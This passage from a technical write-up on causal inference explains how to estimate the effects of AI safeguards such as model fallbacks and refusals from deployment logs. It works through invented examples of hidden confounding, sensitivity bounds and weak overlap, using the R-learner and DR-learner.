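Of the 100 switched users, the 80 in a crisis have 44.4 good outcomes on average and the other 20 have 15.6, for a total of 60, or 60%. The 900 unswitched users have 630, or 70%. These are the same numbers as before, so the R-learner computes the same residuals and again estimates an effect of −10 points. A company that believed this estimate would withdraw the switch from group A, which would leave the rate of good outcomes at 68.5%. Extending the switch to everyone would raise it to 73.5%.

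*LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the bias at each x. In group A, the switched users' rate of 60% is 13.5 points below the rate the whole group would have with the switch. The unswitched users' rate of 70% is 1.5 points above the rate the whole group would have without it. The bias is −13.5 − 1.5 = −15 points, so the estimated effect is −10 points when the true effect is +5.

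The bias is simpler to calculate when a crisis lowers the outcome by the same amount with and without the switch. It is then that amount multiplied by the difference between the shares of switched and unswitched users who are in a crisis. Here those shares are 80% and 13.3%, and a crisis lowers the outcome by 22.5 points, so the bias is again 15 points.

The crisis is a very strong confounder. The odds of a switch are 2 to 3 for users in a crisis and 1 to 39 for the rest, a 26-fold difference. If the crisis raised the chance of a switch only from 8% to 18%, the bias would be 4 points. An estimate of −10 would then mean a true effect of −6, so it would exaggerate the harm but have the right sign.

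More data makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 users, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of −10 runs roughly from −42 to +22 and contains the true effect. With 10,000 users it runs from −13 to −7, and with a million from −10.3 to −9.7.

Hidden confounding can be especially damaging where the safeguard is rare, because the few users who get it may be very unusual. Verronneau, Ortiz-Angel and Perchet (2026), in *Should They Shoot?*, simulated this for footballers deciding whether to shoot. A hidden factor, such as a player's view of the pitch, raised both the chance of a shot and the chance of scoring from it. Where players shot less than 10% of the time, shooting was the better choice in only 5% of cases. But the shots in the data came mostly from players with a hidden advantage, and a neural network trained on them got the sign of the effect wrong 87%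 of the time.

### Why no check on the log reveals the error

Analysts choose the effect function with the lowest R-loss on held-out users. In group A, the expected R-loss is 0.2130 for an estimate of −10 points and 0.2150 for the true effect of +5 points. With enough held-out users, analysts will therefore choose the −10 estimate over the true effect.

Switching estimators doesn't help either. Verronneau and colleagues point out that standard estimators of conditional effects all learn the same biased contrast. Kireyev, who compares four estimators of how refusals affect users, warns that agreement among them is not evidence against hidden confounding, because all four assume there is none. The two accounts of group A produce identical logs, so no calculation on the log can distinguish them. *A Partial Initialization Strategy to Mitigate the Overfitting Problem in CATE Estimation* (Zhou,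 Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore corrects the contrast with data from a small randomised trial.

*From Text to Treatment Effects* (Arno, Rabaey and Demeester, 2024) used synthetic medical records in which five symptoms affected both whether a patient got antibiotics and how many days the patient stayed at home. It trained the R-learner and three other methods on 300 to 9,000 records, with and without the symptom data. At 300 records, including the symptoms made little difference for most methods. As the data grew, the methods given the symptoms improved steadily, while those without them improved little or not at all. Confounding was only part of the reason. The effect of antibiotics also depended on the symptoms, so methods without them missed real differences between patients as well.

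### Where hidden confounders come from

Staff who decide who gets a safeguard often act on information they don't record. A reviewer who reads a conversation before restricting an account may react to its tone or to a similar case last month. These unrecorded reasons can bias the estimated effect in either direction. The safeguard will look worse than it is if reviewers step in for the people in most trouble, and better than it would be for everyone else if they step in where they expect it to work.

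Automated systems may also use information that the analyst can't see. Possible examples include the account trust signals that Anthropic considers for its Opus safeguards and OpenAI's temporary safety summaries. A company may have good privacy reasons for withholding either from analysts.

Users' own choices also affect who gets a fallback. On Fable, people can turn off automatic switching, and on Opus 5 some verified professionals face looser restrictions. If the log omits these exemptions, the analyst will compare ordinary users who got a fallback with a group that includes more professionals, who would probably have finished their tasks anyway, so the fallback will look more harmful than it is.

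Sometimes a whole organisation shares a hidden confounder, such as an exemption for all its staff. *Causal Machine Learning for Multilevel Studies with Unmeasured Cluster-Level Covariates* (Suk and Li, 2026) modifies the R-learner for this situation, using pupils in schools as an example. If all the pupils in a school do better than their covariates predict, and more of them than predicted take an advanced course, the school probably has some unrecorded advantage. The method infers such factors from residuals within each school and adjusts for them. In simulations, it removed nearly all the ordinary R-learner's bias. But an analyst could use it only where an organisation has both treated and untreated users, and it wouldn't detect a crisis that affects one employee.

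Not every unrecorded influence is a confounder. A chance event, such as a bug that makes a classifier fire at random, is useful to an analyst because it affects who gets the safeguard but has no connection with how those users would otherwise have fared.

### Text as an incomplete record

Even an analyst with the full text of every conversation has to turn it into numbers. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Kireyev adjusts for an embedding with 1,024 numbers and a score for how risky the prompt is, but notes that these could miss a feature of the user's style or a sign that the prompt is a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its restrictions. If the model refuses jailbreaks more often, and their writers are also more likely to keep trying, the estimated effect of a refusal will be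 biased.

Arno and colleagues measured how much is lost by using embeddings of clinical notes in place of the symptoms. A language model wrote a note for each synthetic patient from the patient's symptoms. With 3,000 records, methods given embeddings of the notes did better than methods given no information on the symptoms, but worse than methods given the symptoms themselves. An embedding model specialised in medicine did about as well as a general one. Arno and colleagues suspect that the embeddings contain most of the information but spread it over many numbers, which makes it hard for a small network to extract. If so, more data or a better network would narrow the gap, but neither would recover information that the embedding had lost.

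*Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) addresses the case where compressing the covariates loses information. It shows when this loss makes a conditional effect impossible to determine, and proposes a way to estimate bounds on the resulting bias. An analyst who has the full covariates could use it to check whether a compressed version is safe to use.

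An embedding of a message cannot recover information that the user left out of the message. Someone in a crisis, for example, may send an ordinary request for help with a cover letter. If the system treats that request differently because of what the person said last week, its text does not contain the reason, however well the analyst encodes it.

### What the company can store

A company has an advantage over a hospital here, because software usually makes the decision and the company can record everything the software used. Suppose a routing rule uses a classifier score, an account flag and the user's own setting, and the log stores all three as they stood at that moment. Among users with the same three values, nothing else about a user can affect who gets the safeguard, so any remaining differences between them aren't confounders, even if they affect the outcome. The analyst doesn't need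 the text to remove confounding, because the text affected the decision only through the score.

However, the rule, like any fixed cut-off, may leave nobody to compare. If the crisis in group A affected switching only by raising a score, storing the score would remove the confounding, but no untreated users would have the same scores as the treated ones.

The company has to store the inputs when it makes the decision. Running today's classifier on last year's conversations gives today's scores rather than the ones used in the decision, and a deleted safety summary can't be recreated. The company also has to store human overrides and exemptions, because one unrecorded exception to the rule can again make assignment depend on information missing from the log.

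If some inputs are too sensitive to use in a future routing rule, the analyst can still adjust for them by including them in the nuisance models and leaving them out of the final effect function. The DR-learner is the better method here for estimating an average over all users. The R-learner would give 71% of the weight to the fifth of group A who are in a crisis, because their treatment is harder to predict.

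Ma, Frauen and colleagues developed a version of this idea for medicine, where a chatbot may have only a patient's description of the symptoms but its developers have full medical records. They estimate effects from the records, have a language model write the description each patient might have given, and then learn how the effect varies with the description. A company could do the same with a well-documented sample of its users. The estimates would be reliable only if the generated messages resembled real ones and real messages revealed nothing relevant to the outcome beyond what was in the records.

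### The range without any assumption

When the inputs are missing from the log, the analyst can still calculate how far a hidden confounder could move the estimate. In group A, 60 of the 100 switched users had good outcomes. How the other 900 would have fared with the switch is unknown, so the rate with everyone switched could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. Without the switch, 630 of 900 users had good outcomes and the other 100 are unknown, so the rate with nobody switched is between 63% and 73%. The effect of switching is therefore between −67 points (6 − 73) and +33 points (96 − 63).

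These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. For a yes/no outcome, they are always 100 points apart and the range between them includes zero. Group B's range, for example, is −46 to +54. An analyst therefore can't tell from the log whether a safeguard helps or harms on average without assuming something about how the company chose the users.

One way to narrow the range is to assume that hidden confounding affects only a given share of people. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives limits under this assumption, for confounding of any strength. Even a small share can matter. Suppose staff switched 14 of the 1,000 users in group A because they saw that those users were heading for a bad outcome, which the switch couldn't prevent. The other 86 switched users include all 60 with good outcomes, a rate of about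 70%, which is the same as for unswitched users, so the 14 could account for all of the apparent harm.

Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, limit the number of hidden types of people instead. With few types, the range for the average effect is narrower than Manski's. Above a certain number of types, which they calculate from the data, the two ranges are the same. The method has to separate the types by their outcomes, so it would need a more detailed outcome than good or bad.

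### Limits on the odds of getting the safeguard

Sensitivity analysis more often involves assuming a limit on how strong the hidden factor is. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's measure of this limit is Γ (gamma). If two users have the same covariates, one's odds of getting the safeguard are assumed to be at most Γ times the other's. Kireyev uses Γ to check the refusal estimates. In the crisis example, Γ is 26.

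The marginal sensitivity model assumes that knowing the hidden factor would multiply or divide the average odds of treatment for users with covariates x by at most Λ (lambda). If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. In group A, the average odds are 1 to 9 and the odds in a crisis are 2 to 3, which is six times as high, so Λ is 6.

Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *B-Learner*, use this model to find the lowest and highest possible τ(x) for any chosen Λ. Suppose the outcome is yes/no and the odds can differ by at most a factor of Λ. Then the share of unswitched users who would have a good outcome with the switch is between 1/Λ and Λ times the share of switched users who do. The same limits apply to bad outcomes, and to outcomes without the switch.

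In group A, switched users had bad outcomes 40% of the time and unswitched users 30% of the time. If Λ = 4/3, the unswitched users' rate could have been as low as 30% with the switch, and the switched users' rate could have been as high as 40% without it. The whole group's rate of good outcomes would then be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 70% = 69% with or without the switch, so the highest possible effect is zero.

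| Λ | Group A (points) | Group B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +20 |
| 4/3 | −23 to 0 | +10 to +29 |
| 5/3 | −33 to +6 | 0 to +34 |
| 2 | −39 to +11 | −9 to +37 |
| 6 | −58 to +26 | −35 to +48 |
| No limit | −67 to +33 | −46 to +54 |

A hidden factor could thus erase the apparent harm in group A by moving some users' chance of a switch from 10% to 13% and others' to 8%. Its effect on routing would be much weaker than the crisis's, but it would have to be related to the outcome in the most damaging way possible, whereas the crisis is only moderately related to the outcome. Group B's benefit remains until Λ reaches 5/3, which allows chances of a switch between 71% and 87% around the average of 80%.

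The B-Learner estimates these limits from a real log as functions of the covariates. It cross-fits models of the propensity and the outcomes, including the best and worst parts of the outcome distribution. It then combines them into a pseudo-outcome for each row and regresses this on the covariates. With Λ = 1, it is the DR-learner. It has its own quasi-oracle guarantee that, under suitable conditions, the limits converge as fast as if the nuisance functions were known. In a simulation, a few hundred observations were enough for it to perform about as well as with the true nuisance functions. If its model of the outcome quantiles is wrong, the limits tend to be too wide rather than exclude the true effect.

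The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of Λ, which can't be determined from the data. Oprescu and colleagues suggest either judging whether a hidden factor could be as important as the recorded ones, or finding the Λ at which the decision would change and judging whether that value is plausible. They took the second approach with survey data on 9,915 Americans, where eligibility for a 401(k), a workplace pension plan, appears to increase wealth. At a Λ of about 1.8, roughly half of the lower limits were negative.

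### Limits on how much the hidden factor explains

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) argues that limits on the odds assume more than necessary, because Λ depends on the most extreme user while the bias depends on averages. Suppose that 1% of group A is exempt from the switch and the log doesn't record this. Their odds of getting it are zero, so no finite Λ is large enough, and the analyst is left with the range −67 to +33. But such a small group can't cause much bias in an estimate for the other 99%.

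Their alternative asks how much of the remaining variation the hidden factor explains. If the effect is the same for everyone in a group, then

|bias| ≤ S · √( R²_Y · R²_W / (1 − R²_W) ).

R²_W is the share of the variation in who gets the safeguard that the hidden factor explains, after accounting for the covariates. R²_Y is the corresponding share for the outcome, after accounting for the covariates and the safeguard. S is the square root of the ratio of the outcome's unexplained variance to that of safeguard assignment, and it can be estimated from the log.

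In group A, these variances are 0.213 and 0.09, so S is 1.54. The hidden crisis explains 25% of the variation in who gets the switch but 2.9% of the variation in outcomes. The formula gives 1.54 × √(0.029 × 0.25/0.75) = 0.15, which here equals the bias of 15 points. The secret exemption explains only 0.11% of the variation in who gets the switch (R²_W). Even if it explained all the remaining variation in outcomes, the bias could be at most about 5 points, too little to reverse an estimate of −10.

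Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend reporting a robustness value, the smallest share of both treatment and outcome that a hidden factor would have to explain to change the conclusion. Ignoring sampling error, a hidden factor could reduce group A's estimate to zero if it explained 6.3% of each, and group B's if it explained 15% of each.

Recorded covariates can help show whether such numbers are realistic. If the earlier distress flag had been missing from the log of both groups, it would have been a hidden factor explaining 49% of the variation in who gets the switch and 5.6% of the variation in outcomes. The hidden crisis is about half as strong on both measures. The flag has a 36-fold difference in odds, which makes the crisis's 26-fold difference more plausible. An analyst who knows that a company routes users largely by signs of distress should therefore take seriously the possibility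 that one of those signs went unrecorded.

The same survey data on 401(k) plans look more robust by this method. Eligible people had $19,559 more in financial assets than ineligible people, and adjusting for recorded differences reduced this to about $9,000. Chernozhukov and colleagues then considered whether firms offering the plans might also contribute more to their workers' savings. They judged that such differences between firms could explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets and 3% in eligibility. This would bias the estimate by at most $4,196. Allowing for this bias, the lower confidence limit for the average effect was still $2,497. When they divided people into four income groups, only the second-lowest group's confidence interval extended slightly below zero. An analyst of safeguards could do the same for each type of account if someone who knows the routing system can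 describe the likely confounders this concretely.

### When the decision survives

A company that weighs gains and losses equally needs only the sign of τ(x) to decide who should get a safeguard. The contrast has the right sign if the bias is smaller than the contrast or pushes the estimate towards zero. Knowing the direction of the bias can therefore be more useful than knowing a limit on its size.

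Suppose the only plausible hidden factor is distress, which makes a switch more likely and a good outcome less likely, whether or not the user is switched. Switched users then include more people who would fare badly anyway, so comparing them with unswitched users makes the switch look worse than it is. Group B's estimate of +20 is therefore too low, and the decision to switch that group is safe however strong the factor is. Group A's −10 could come from the bias alone. Unrecorded exemptions for professionals bias the estimates in the same direction. Under either kind of confounding, evidence that a safeguard helps is more trustworthy than evidence that it harms, but this no longer holds if staff favoured switching the users they expected to benefit.

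If the direction is unknown, the company can act only where the whole range lies on one side of zero. With Λ = 1.5, group B's range is about +5 to +31 and group A's is −29 to +4, so the company would switch group B and defer the decision on group A. Oprescu and colleagues use this rule in a simulated test, sending cases whose range includes zero to an expert. With a safeguard, the company could instead keep the present rule for group A while it runs a small experiment on that group.

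A company that has to decide at once could choose the option with the smaller worst-case loss. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2018), in *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding*, derive rules of this kind from their own limits on conditional effects. With Λ = 6, the company could lose up to 58 points by switching group A and up to 26 by not switching it, so it would not switch. In the crisis example this is the wrong choice, but the loss is only 5 points.

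Verronneau and colleagues try to correct the sign of the estimated effect using the players' recorded decisions. Professional footballers tend to shoot when shooting is a good idea, so the method pulls the estimate towards negative values where players rarely shoot. In the simulation, this cut the rate of wrong signs in those situations from 87% to 63%. The method would work poorly for most safeguards, because a classifier that looks for dangerous biology or signs of distress does not choose the users who would benefit most. Treating its choices as expert advice would make the existing routing rule look right wherever the evidence was weakest.

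## When some users almost always or almost never get the safeguard

With hidden confounding, the R-learner's theorem still holds, but for a quantity other than the safeguard's true effect. Without overlap, the theorem doesn't apply, and the log may contain no evidence about the effect on users who always or never get the safeguard.

An invented log of 100,000 conversations shows the problem. The safeguard is a fallback to a weaker model, the outcome is whether the user completed a task, and there is no hidden confounding.

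| Kind of conversation | Number | Propensity | With fallback | Without | True effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 95,000 | 0.001 | 95 | 94,905 | −5 |
| Borderline | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −5 |
| Virology | 3,000 | 0.999 | 2,997 | 3 | −30 |

Overlap is weak for everyday and virology conversations because nearly all conversations in each group got the same treatment. If a fixed cut-off had diverted all 3,000 virology conversations, that group would have no overlap.

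An analyst can also create an apparent lack of overlap by using too much information. A classifier takes the text of a request as input, so the full text may predict its output perfectly. But if two requests differ only in a word that triggers the classifier and is irrelevant to the task, the two users are still comparable, and the analyst only needs to leave that word out of the analysis.

### What the guarantee loses

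The theorem bounds the regret, which weights the squared error in τ by e(1 − e). At a propensity of 0.001 the weight is about 0.001, so an error of 30 points adds only 0.00009 to the regret. In the earlier example, the regret at a million records was 0.0001, and an estimate could have that regret and still be 30 points off for every user with a propensity of 0.001.

The overlap condition limits how large the error in τ can be when the regret is small. Wei, Jha and Page show in *PAC-Causal Learnability* that if every propensity lies between η and 1 − η, the mean squared error in τ is at most the regret divided by η(1 − η). With a regret of 0.0001, the root mean squared error is at most 10 points for η = 0.01 and 32 points for η = 0.001. Nie and Wager give a looser limit, dividing by η² instead, which would allow an error of 100 points at η = 0.01. If no positive η satisfies the condition,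 a small regret does not limit the error.

Under a fixed rule, W equals e for every user in the group, so the treatment residual is zero. The R-loss for those users is then (Y − m(X))² whatever τ is, so an effect of −30 points fits the log just as well as one of +30. The R-learner still returns an estimate for them, but it comes from the penalty or from other users whom the fitting method treats as similar, such as those with borderline conversations.

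Errors in the propensity model can make the result even more misleading. Suppose the rule diverts every virology conversation, but the model estimates their propensity at 0.98 and the estimated average outcome is 1 point too high. Every treatment residual is then 0.02, and the outcome residuals average −0.01. The best-fitting effect is −0.01/0.02, a loss of 50 points. This estimate is the ratio of two modelling errors and doesn't measure the fallback's effect.

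### Smaller propensities need better models and more users

When overlap is weak, the log does contain evidence, but small errors in the nuisance functions can outweigh it. The table applies the earlier formula for these errors to a group whose true effect is −10 points. The estimated propensity is 2.5 points too high and the estimated average outcome is 2 points too high.

| Propensity | Weight e(1 − e) | Fitted effect (points) | Users needed, relative to a coin toss |
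|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −9.8 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −9.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | −4.7 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | +25 | 250 |

At a propensity of 0.01, the errors make the estimated harm half its true size, and at 0.001 they make the safeguard appear to have a large benefit. Orthogonality still makes the bias depend on products of errors, but the formula divides those products by a number close to zero.

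The last column shows how many users the analyst needs for the same precision if the nuisance functions are exact. No other method can avoid this requirement. Wei and colleagues study how many records a method needs to keep its error below ε, with high probability, in every situation the analyst considers possible. They prove that, for any method, this number grows in proportion to 1/(η(1 − η)ε²) when outcomes have normally distributed noise. If the analyst can't rule out propensities arbitrarily close to zero, no single number of records is enough for all these situations.

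Their guarantee for the R-learner also requires the products of nuisance errors to be at most a small multiple of η(1 − η)ε. Ignoring constants, an analyst who wants an error of 5 points could tolerate nuisance errors of about 11 points at a propensity of 0.5, but only about 2 points at 0.01.

The R-learner's good results in simulations are weak evidence of how well it works when some users almost always or almost never get the safeguard. In Nie and Wager's simulation with complicated nuisance functions and a simple effect, every true propensity was between 0.1 and 0.9.

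### Why the R-learner looks stable

In the invented log, only three virology conversations went without the fallback. Suppose the outcome models correctly predict that 40% of virology users complete their task with the fallback and 70% without it. The DR-learner divides the prediction error for each user who didn't get the fallback by 0.001, so that user's pseudo-outcome is about −300 after a success and +700 after a failure. The average for all virology users would be −60 percentage points if all three succeeded and +40 if all three failed.

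The R-learner gives the three conversations a weight of about 1 each and the other 2,997 about a millionth each, so the group counts as roughly three rows. Suppose the penalty pulls each group's estimate towards −5 points as strongly as 50 rows would, where −5 is the effect in the other two groups. The R-learner's estimate for virology then falls between −8 and −2.5, whatever happened in the three conversations. The DR-learner counts the group as 3,000 rows, so the same penalty hardly affects its estimate, which falls between −59 and +39.

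The true effect is −30. The DR-learner's estimate would vary so much between logs that an analyst would notice something was wrong. The R-learner's estimate would be wrong for every log but would barely vary, so the analyst could miss the error.

A single overall estimate can hide the same lack of information. If the analyst fits one effect for everybody, borderline conversations get 84% of the weight and virology conversations get 0.5%. The R-learner's estimate is then about −5.1 points, with a standard error of roughly 2 points. But the average effect on the conversations that got the fallback is −23 points, because most of them were about virology.

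In experiments, weighting like the R-learner's often looks like a clear improvement. Hess and colleagues tested a learner for sequences of treatments. When there is only one decision, its weights match the R-learner's. As they reduced overlap in simulated data, the DR-learner's typical error rose from 0.06 to 0.20 and their learner's from 0.03 to 0.08. Lengthening the sequences also reduces overlap, and when they did this in a test built on intensive-care records, the DR-learner's error rose from 0.04 to 1.57 and their learner's from 0.03 to 0.17. Ma and colleagues' learner, which estimates long-term effects, also gives less weight to users with weak overlap, including those whose long-term outcome was unlikely to be recorded.

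Such weighting works well if the safeguard's effect where overlap is weak follows a pattern that the analyst can learn from other users. The effect doesn't follow such a pattern in the invented log, and the analyst couldn't discover this from the borderline conversations.

### Clipping the propensities

A common remedy is clipping, which replaces every estimated propensity below a threshold, such as 0.05, with the threshold itself, and caps high propensities in the same way. The DR-learner would then multiply the prediction errors of the three unswitched virology users by 20 instead of 1,000.

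Clipping makes the estimate less noisy, but it also removes most of the correction from observed outcomes. If the model of outcomes without the fallback is off by 20 points for virology users, the unclipped DR-learner corrects the whole error on average, while the clipped version corrects only 0.4 points. The clipped estimate is therefore close to the T-learner's, and its accuracy depends on how well the outcome model extrapolates.

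Clipping harms the R-learner in another way, by adding a deliberate error to the propensity. For a group with a propensity of 0.01 and a true effect of −10 points, raising the propensity to 0.05 changes the fitted effect to −8.6 if the estimated average outcome is exact, and to −1.7 if that estimate is 2 points too high. Hess and colleagues point out that an analyst can't calibrate the clipping threshold, because that would require the outcomes missing from the log.

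### Trimming the log

Trimming removes users with extreme propensities from the analysis. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) worked out which users to drop to estimate the average effect for the rest most precisely. Under some conditions the best choice depends only on the propensity, and keeping users with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 is a good approximation for a wide range of data. The analyst chooses whom to drop without looking at outcomes, so the choice can't favour a particular result.

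Crump and colleagues applied their method to well-known data on a job-training programme, in which most people in the comparison group were very unlike the trainees. The method dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 people. The variance of the estimated average effect fell by a factor of about 160,000, because the average now described only the remaining 312 people.

In the invented log, trimming to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves only the 2,000 borderline conversations, which are 2% of all conversations and include about a quarter of the fallbacks. The effect in this group, −5 points, is the right figure if the company is considering a slight change to the cut-off, because borderline users are the ones whose treatment would change. The same figure is badly misleading if the company is considering exempting virologists.

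After trimming, the company can still find that a safeguard harms some users. Crump and colleagues argue that trimming suits questions like this, where a precise answer for part of the population is useful. The company can also tell from the covariates which users the estimate describes.

### Weighting by overlap

An analyst can give users less weight as their propensity e approaches 0 or 1, instead of dropping them. Crump and colleagues show that weights proportional to e(1 − e) give the most precise weighted average effect if outcomes are equally noisy for everyone. The R-learner uses these weights, so under that condition its single overall estimate is the most precise such average, though not necessarily the most useful.

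Morzywołek, Decruyenaere and Vansteelandt (2023), in *On Weighted Orthogonal Learners for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, treat the R-learner and the DR-learner as members of one family that differ in how they weight users. When there is overlap, all members estimate the same τ(x) if the fitted function is flexible enough to represent τ and uses all the covariates needed to remove confounding. Otherwise, each member estimates its own weighted average of the effect. For example, if the analyst leaves the topic of the conversation out of the effect function, the R-learner averages over topics and gives virology almost no weight, however large the log is.

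Morzywołek and colleagues defend overlap weights with an example from intensive care. Doctors would never consider dialysis for many patients with acute kidney injury, so an estimate of its effect on those patients is of little use. It makes more sense to focus on patients for whom doctors are unsure whether to use it.

The argument applies to everyday conversations, since nobody is proposing to divert questions about holidays, but it is much weaker for virology. A doctor who is certain about a treatment usually has reasons to think it will help or harm the patient. A classifier flags almost every virology question because of the danger of misuse, so its near-certainty is not evidence that the fallback suits those users. They are also the users most likely to complain about it.

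### Penalising complexity where overlap is weak

Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation*, keep every user but make the effect function simpler where overlap is weak. In one version, the strength of the penalty is proportional to

1/(4e(1 − e)) − 1.

This is zero at a propensity of 0.5, about 1.8 at 0.1 and about 24 at 0.01. One way to apply it is dropout, which blanks out covariates at random during training. Before any rescaling, the method would blank each covariate 64% of the time for a user with a propensity of 0.1, and 96% of the time at 0.01. A model trained this way can't distinguish such users well, so it predicts similar effects for them.

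Melnychuk and colleagues compared the adaptive penalty with a constant one in experiments where they knew the true effects. They tried 12 versions of the adaptive penalty with the DR-learner on 77 partly simulated datasets. The worst version was significantly better than the constant penalty on 8% of the datasets, and the best on 77%. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 785 covariates, typical errors under a constant penalty were around 0.7. The version with the formula above reduced these errors by 0.004 to 0.033 with the DR-learner and by 0.000 to 0.031 with the R-learner.

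The R-learner may gain less because it already gives less weight to users with weak overlap. In some versions of the method, that weight cancels the extra penalty, so the penalty is roughly constant where overlap is weak.

The theoretical case for the method depends on the assumption that effects vary little where overlap is weak. This is reasonable if nothing is known about the users, but doubtful for safeguards, because a classifier selects conversations that differ from the rest. In the invented log, a strong adaptive penalty on the DR-learner would make the virology estimate stable but pull it from −30 towards the overall average of about −6, hiding most of the harm.

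### Declining to give an estimate

A company can also report that it can't estimate the effect on virology users from the log. Under a fixed rule, this is the only honest answer unless someone can defend an assumption that links those users to others. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) give an example of such an assumption in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. If the effect is the same for everybody, an analyst can estimate it from the users with overlap and apply it to the rest. But the company is estimating τ(x) because it doubts this.

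If the company declines to give a single figure, it can still report the Manski bounds. If every virology user gets the fallback and 40% complete their task, the bounds are −60 and +40 points. The DR-learner's estimate varied over this same range depending on three conversations.

When overlap is weak, the company needs a rule for when not to report an estimate. It could decide in advance to report none for groups with fewer than, say, 100 users on either treatment. In the invented log, this would exclude virology and also the everyday conversations, since only 95 of those got the fallback. Excluding the everyday conversations matters little, because the company has no plans to divert them. For virology, the company would need another source of evidence, such as randomising the fallback for requests that it judges safe to answer.

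### More covariates, less overlap

Recording more about each user helps guard against hidden confounding, but it also weakens overlap, because the covariates then better predict who gets the safeguard. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes strict overlap, where every propensity lies between η and 1 − η, as a strong requirement when there are many covariates.

D'Amour and colleagues show how strong it is. If strict overlap holds, no model can predict treatment correctly more than a fraction 1 − η of the time. If a model predicts the fallback with 99% accuracy on new users, then η can't be above about 0.01. (High accuracy is easy when a safeguard is rare. In the invented log, always predicting "no fallback" is right 96% of the time, which already rules out any η above 0.041.)

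Strict overlap also limits how much the treated and untreated users can differ on average. Suppose that half the users are treated and that the covariates are p uncorrelated numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within both groups. Then the difference between the two groups' means, averaged over the covariates, is at most

√( [1/(η(1 − η)) − 4] / p ).

For η = 0.1 and an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the limit is 0.08 standard deviations. The groups would have to be almost identical on most of the numbers, which is implausible when a classifier selects conversations by subject. The numbers in real embeddings are correlated, and strong correlation relaxes the limit considerably. The requirement is also easier to satisfy if assignment depends on only a few features of the text and those features have overlap.

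Trimming discards much of the data in this situation. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of users with propensities between η and 1 − η is at most the error rate of the best possible prediction of treatment, divided by η. If the best model is right 99% of the time, trimming to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 keeps at most 10% of the log. As the covariates come closer to predicting treatment perfectly, the share kept falls towards zero. They therefore suggest removing information from the covariates instead of users from the data, provided the remaining information is enough to rule out confounding.

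### Using less of the text

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) develops a method of this kind for text, for questions such as whether polite emails get faster replies than rude ones. The text of an email determines whether it is polite, so adjusting for the full text leaves no overlap. But the analyst needs to adjust only for the parts that also affect the reply, such as the topic.

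Their method trains a language model to predict two numbers for each text, the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it. A second model estimates the propensity from these two numbers alone, and a standard orthogonal estimator combines the predicted outcomes with the propensity. Two texts with the same predicted outcomes count as comparable even if their wording reveals which one was treated. The method still requires overlap, but only among texts that share both numbers.

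Gui and Veitch tested the new method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, depending on the setting, but intervals from a method that used only the outcome predictions contained it in 0% to 2%. The new method also had a smaller average error in seven of the eight settings.

Among real complaints to a US consumer-finance regulator, polite ones were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a reply within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness appeared to raise the chance by 20 points. Gui and Veitch find the adjusted estimate more plausible, but nobody knows the true effect.

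The method would help with a safeguard if its classifier reacted to wording irrelevant to the task. Suppose two novelists want help with the same scene, and only one names a real pathogen. The name triggers the fallback but doesn't make the scene harder to write, so the analyst can ignore it and compare the two. If a virologist names the same pathogen, the name may also indicate a difficult technical question, and ignoring it would then create hidden confounding. The analyst can't tell from the log alone which case applies, and has to use judgement.

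The method also estimates an average effect over the treated texts. It could show that a fallback does harm on average among flagged requests, but not which flagged users it harms.

### Checking overlap before trusting an estimate

A simple first check is to count, for each kind of user the company cares about, how many got the safeguard and how many didn't. Estimated propensities can misrepresent these counts. For example, an estimated virology propensity of 0.98 implies 60 unswitched conversations, but the log contains three.

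Crump and colleagues note that the variance of an estimated effect within a group is σ²/(N e(1 − e)), where N is the number of users and σ² the variance of their outcomes. An experiment that assigned treatment by coin toss would reach the same precision with 4N e(1 − e) users, which is the group's effective sample size. This is 2,000 for the 2,000 borderline conversations, about 380 for the 95,000 everyday ones, and 12 for the 3,000 virology ones. The company should report this figure for each group, because the total of about 2,400 would look reassuring even though most of it comes from the borderline conversations.

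*Testing Limited Overlap* proposes a statistical test that allows for error in the estimated propensities. An analyst can run it on the full log or, after trimming, on the remaining users to check whether they have enough overlap.

Another check tests whether an estimate requires extrapolation. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of severe sepsis, describes a version that King and Zeng proposed in 2006. The analyst checks whether each treated person's covariates lie inside the region that the untreated people's covariates span, and vice versa. If a person's covariates lie outside the other group's region, predicting that person's missing outcome means extrapolating beyond the data. The check works best with a handful of covariates, such as account age and a risk score. With a long embedding, many users will lie outside the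 region even when the groups are fairly similar.

Someone should also read the logs of the exceptions, because the whole estimate for virology depends on the three users who kept the stronger model. They may belong to a verified laboratory, or they may have reworded their requests to get past the classifier. In either case, they probably differ from the other 2,997 virology users in ways that affect the outcome. If the classifier was offline for a minute, the three are a fair sample, though a very small one.

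## Sources of near-random assignment inside deployment logs

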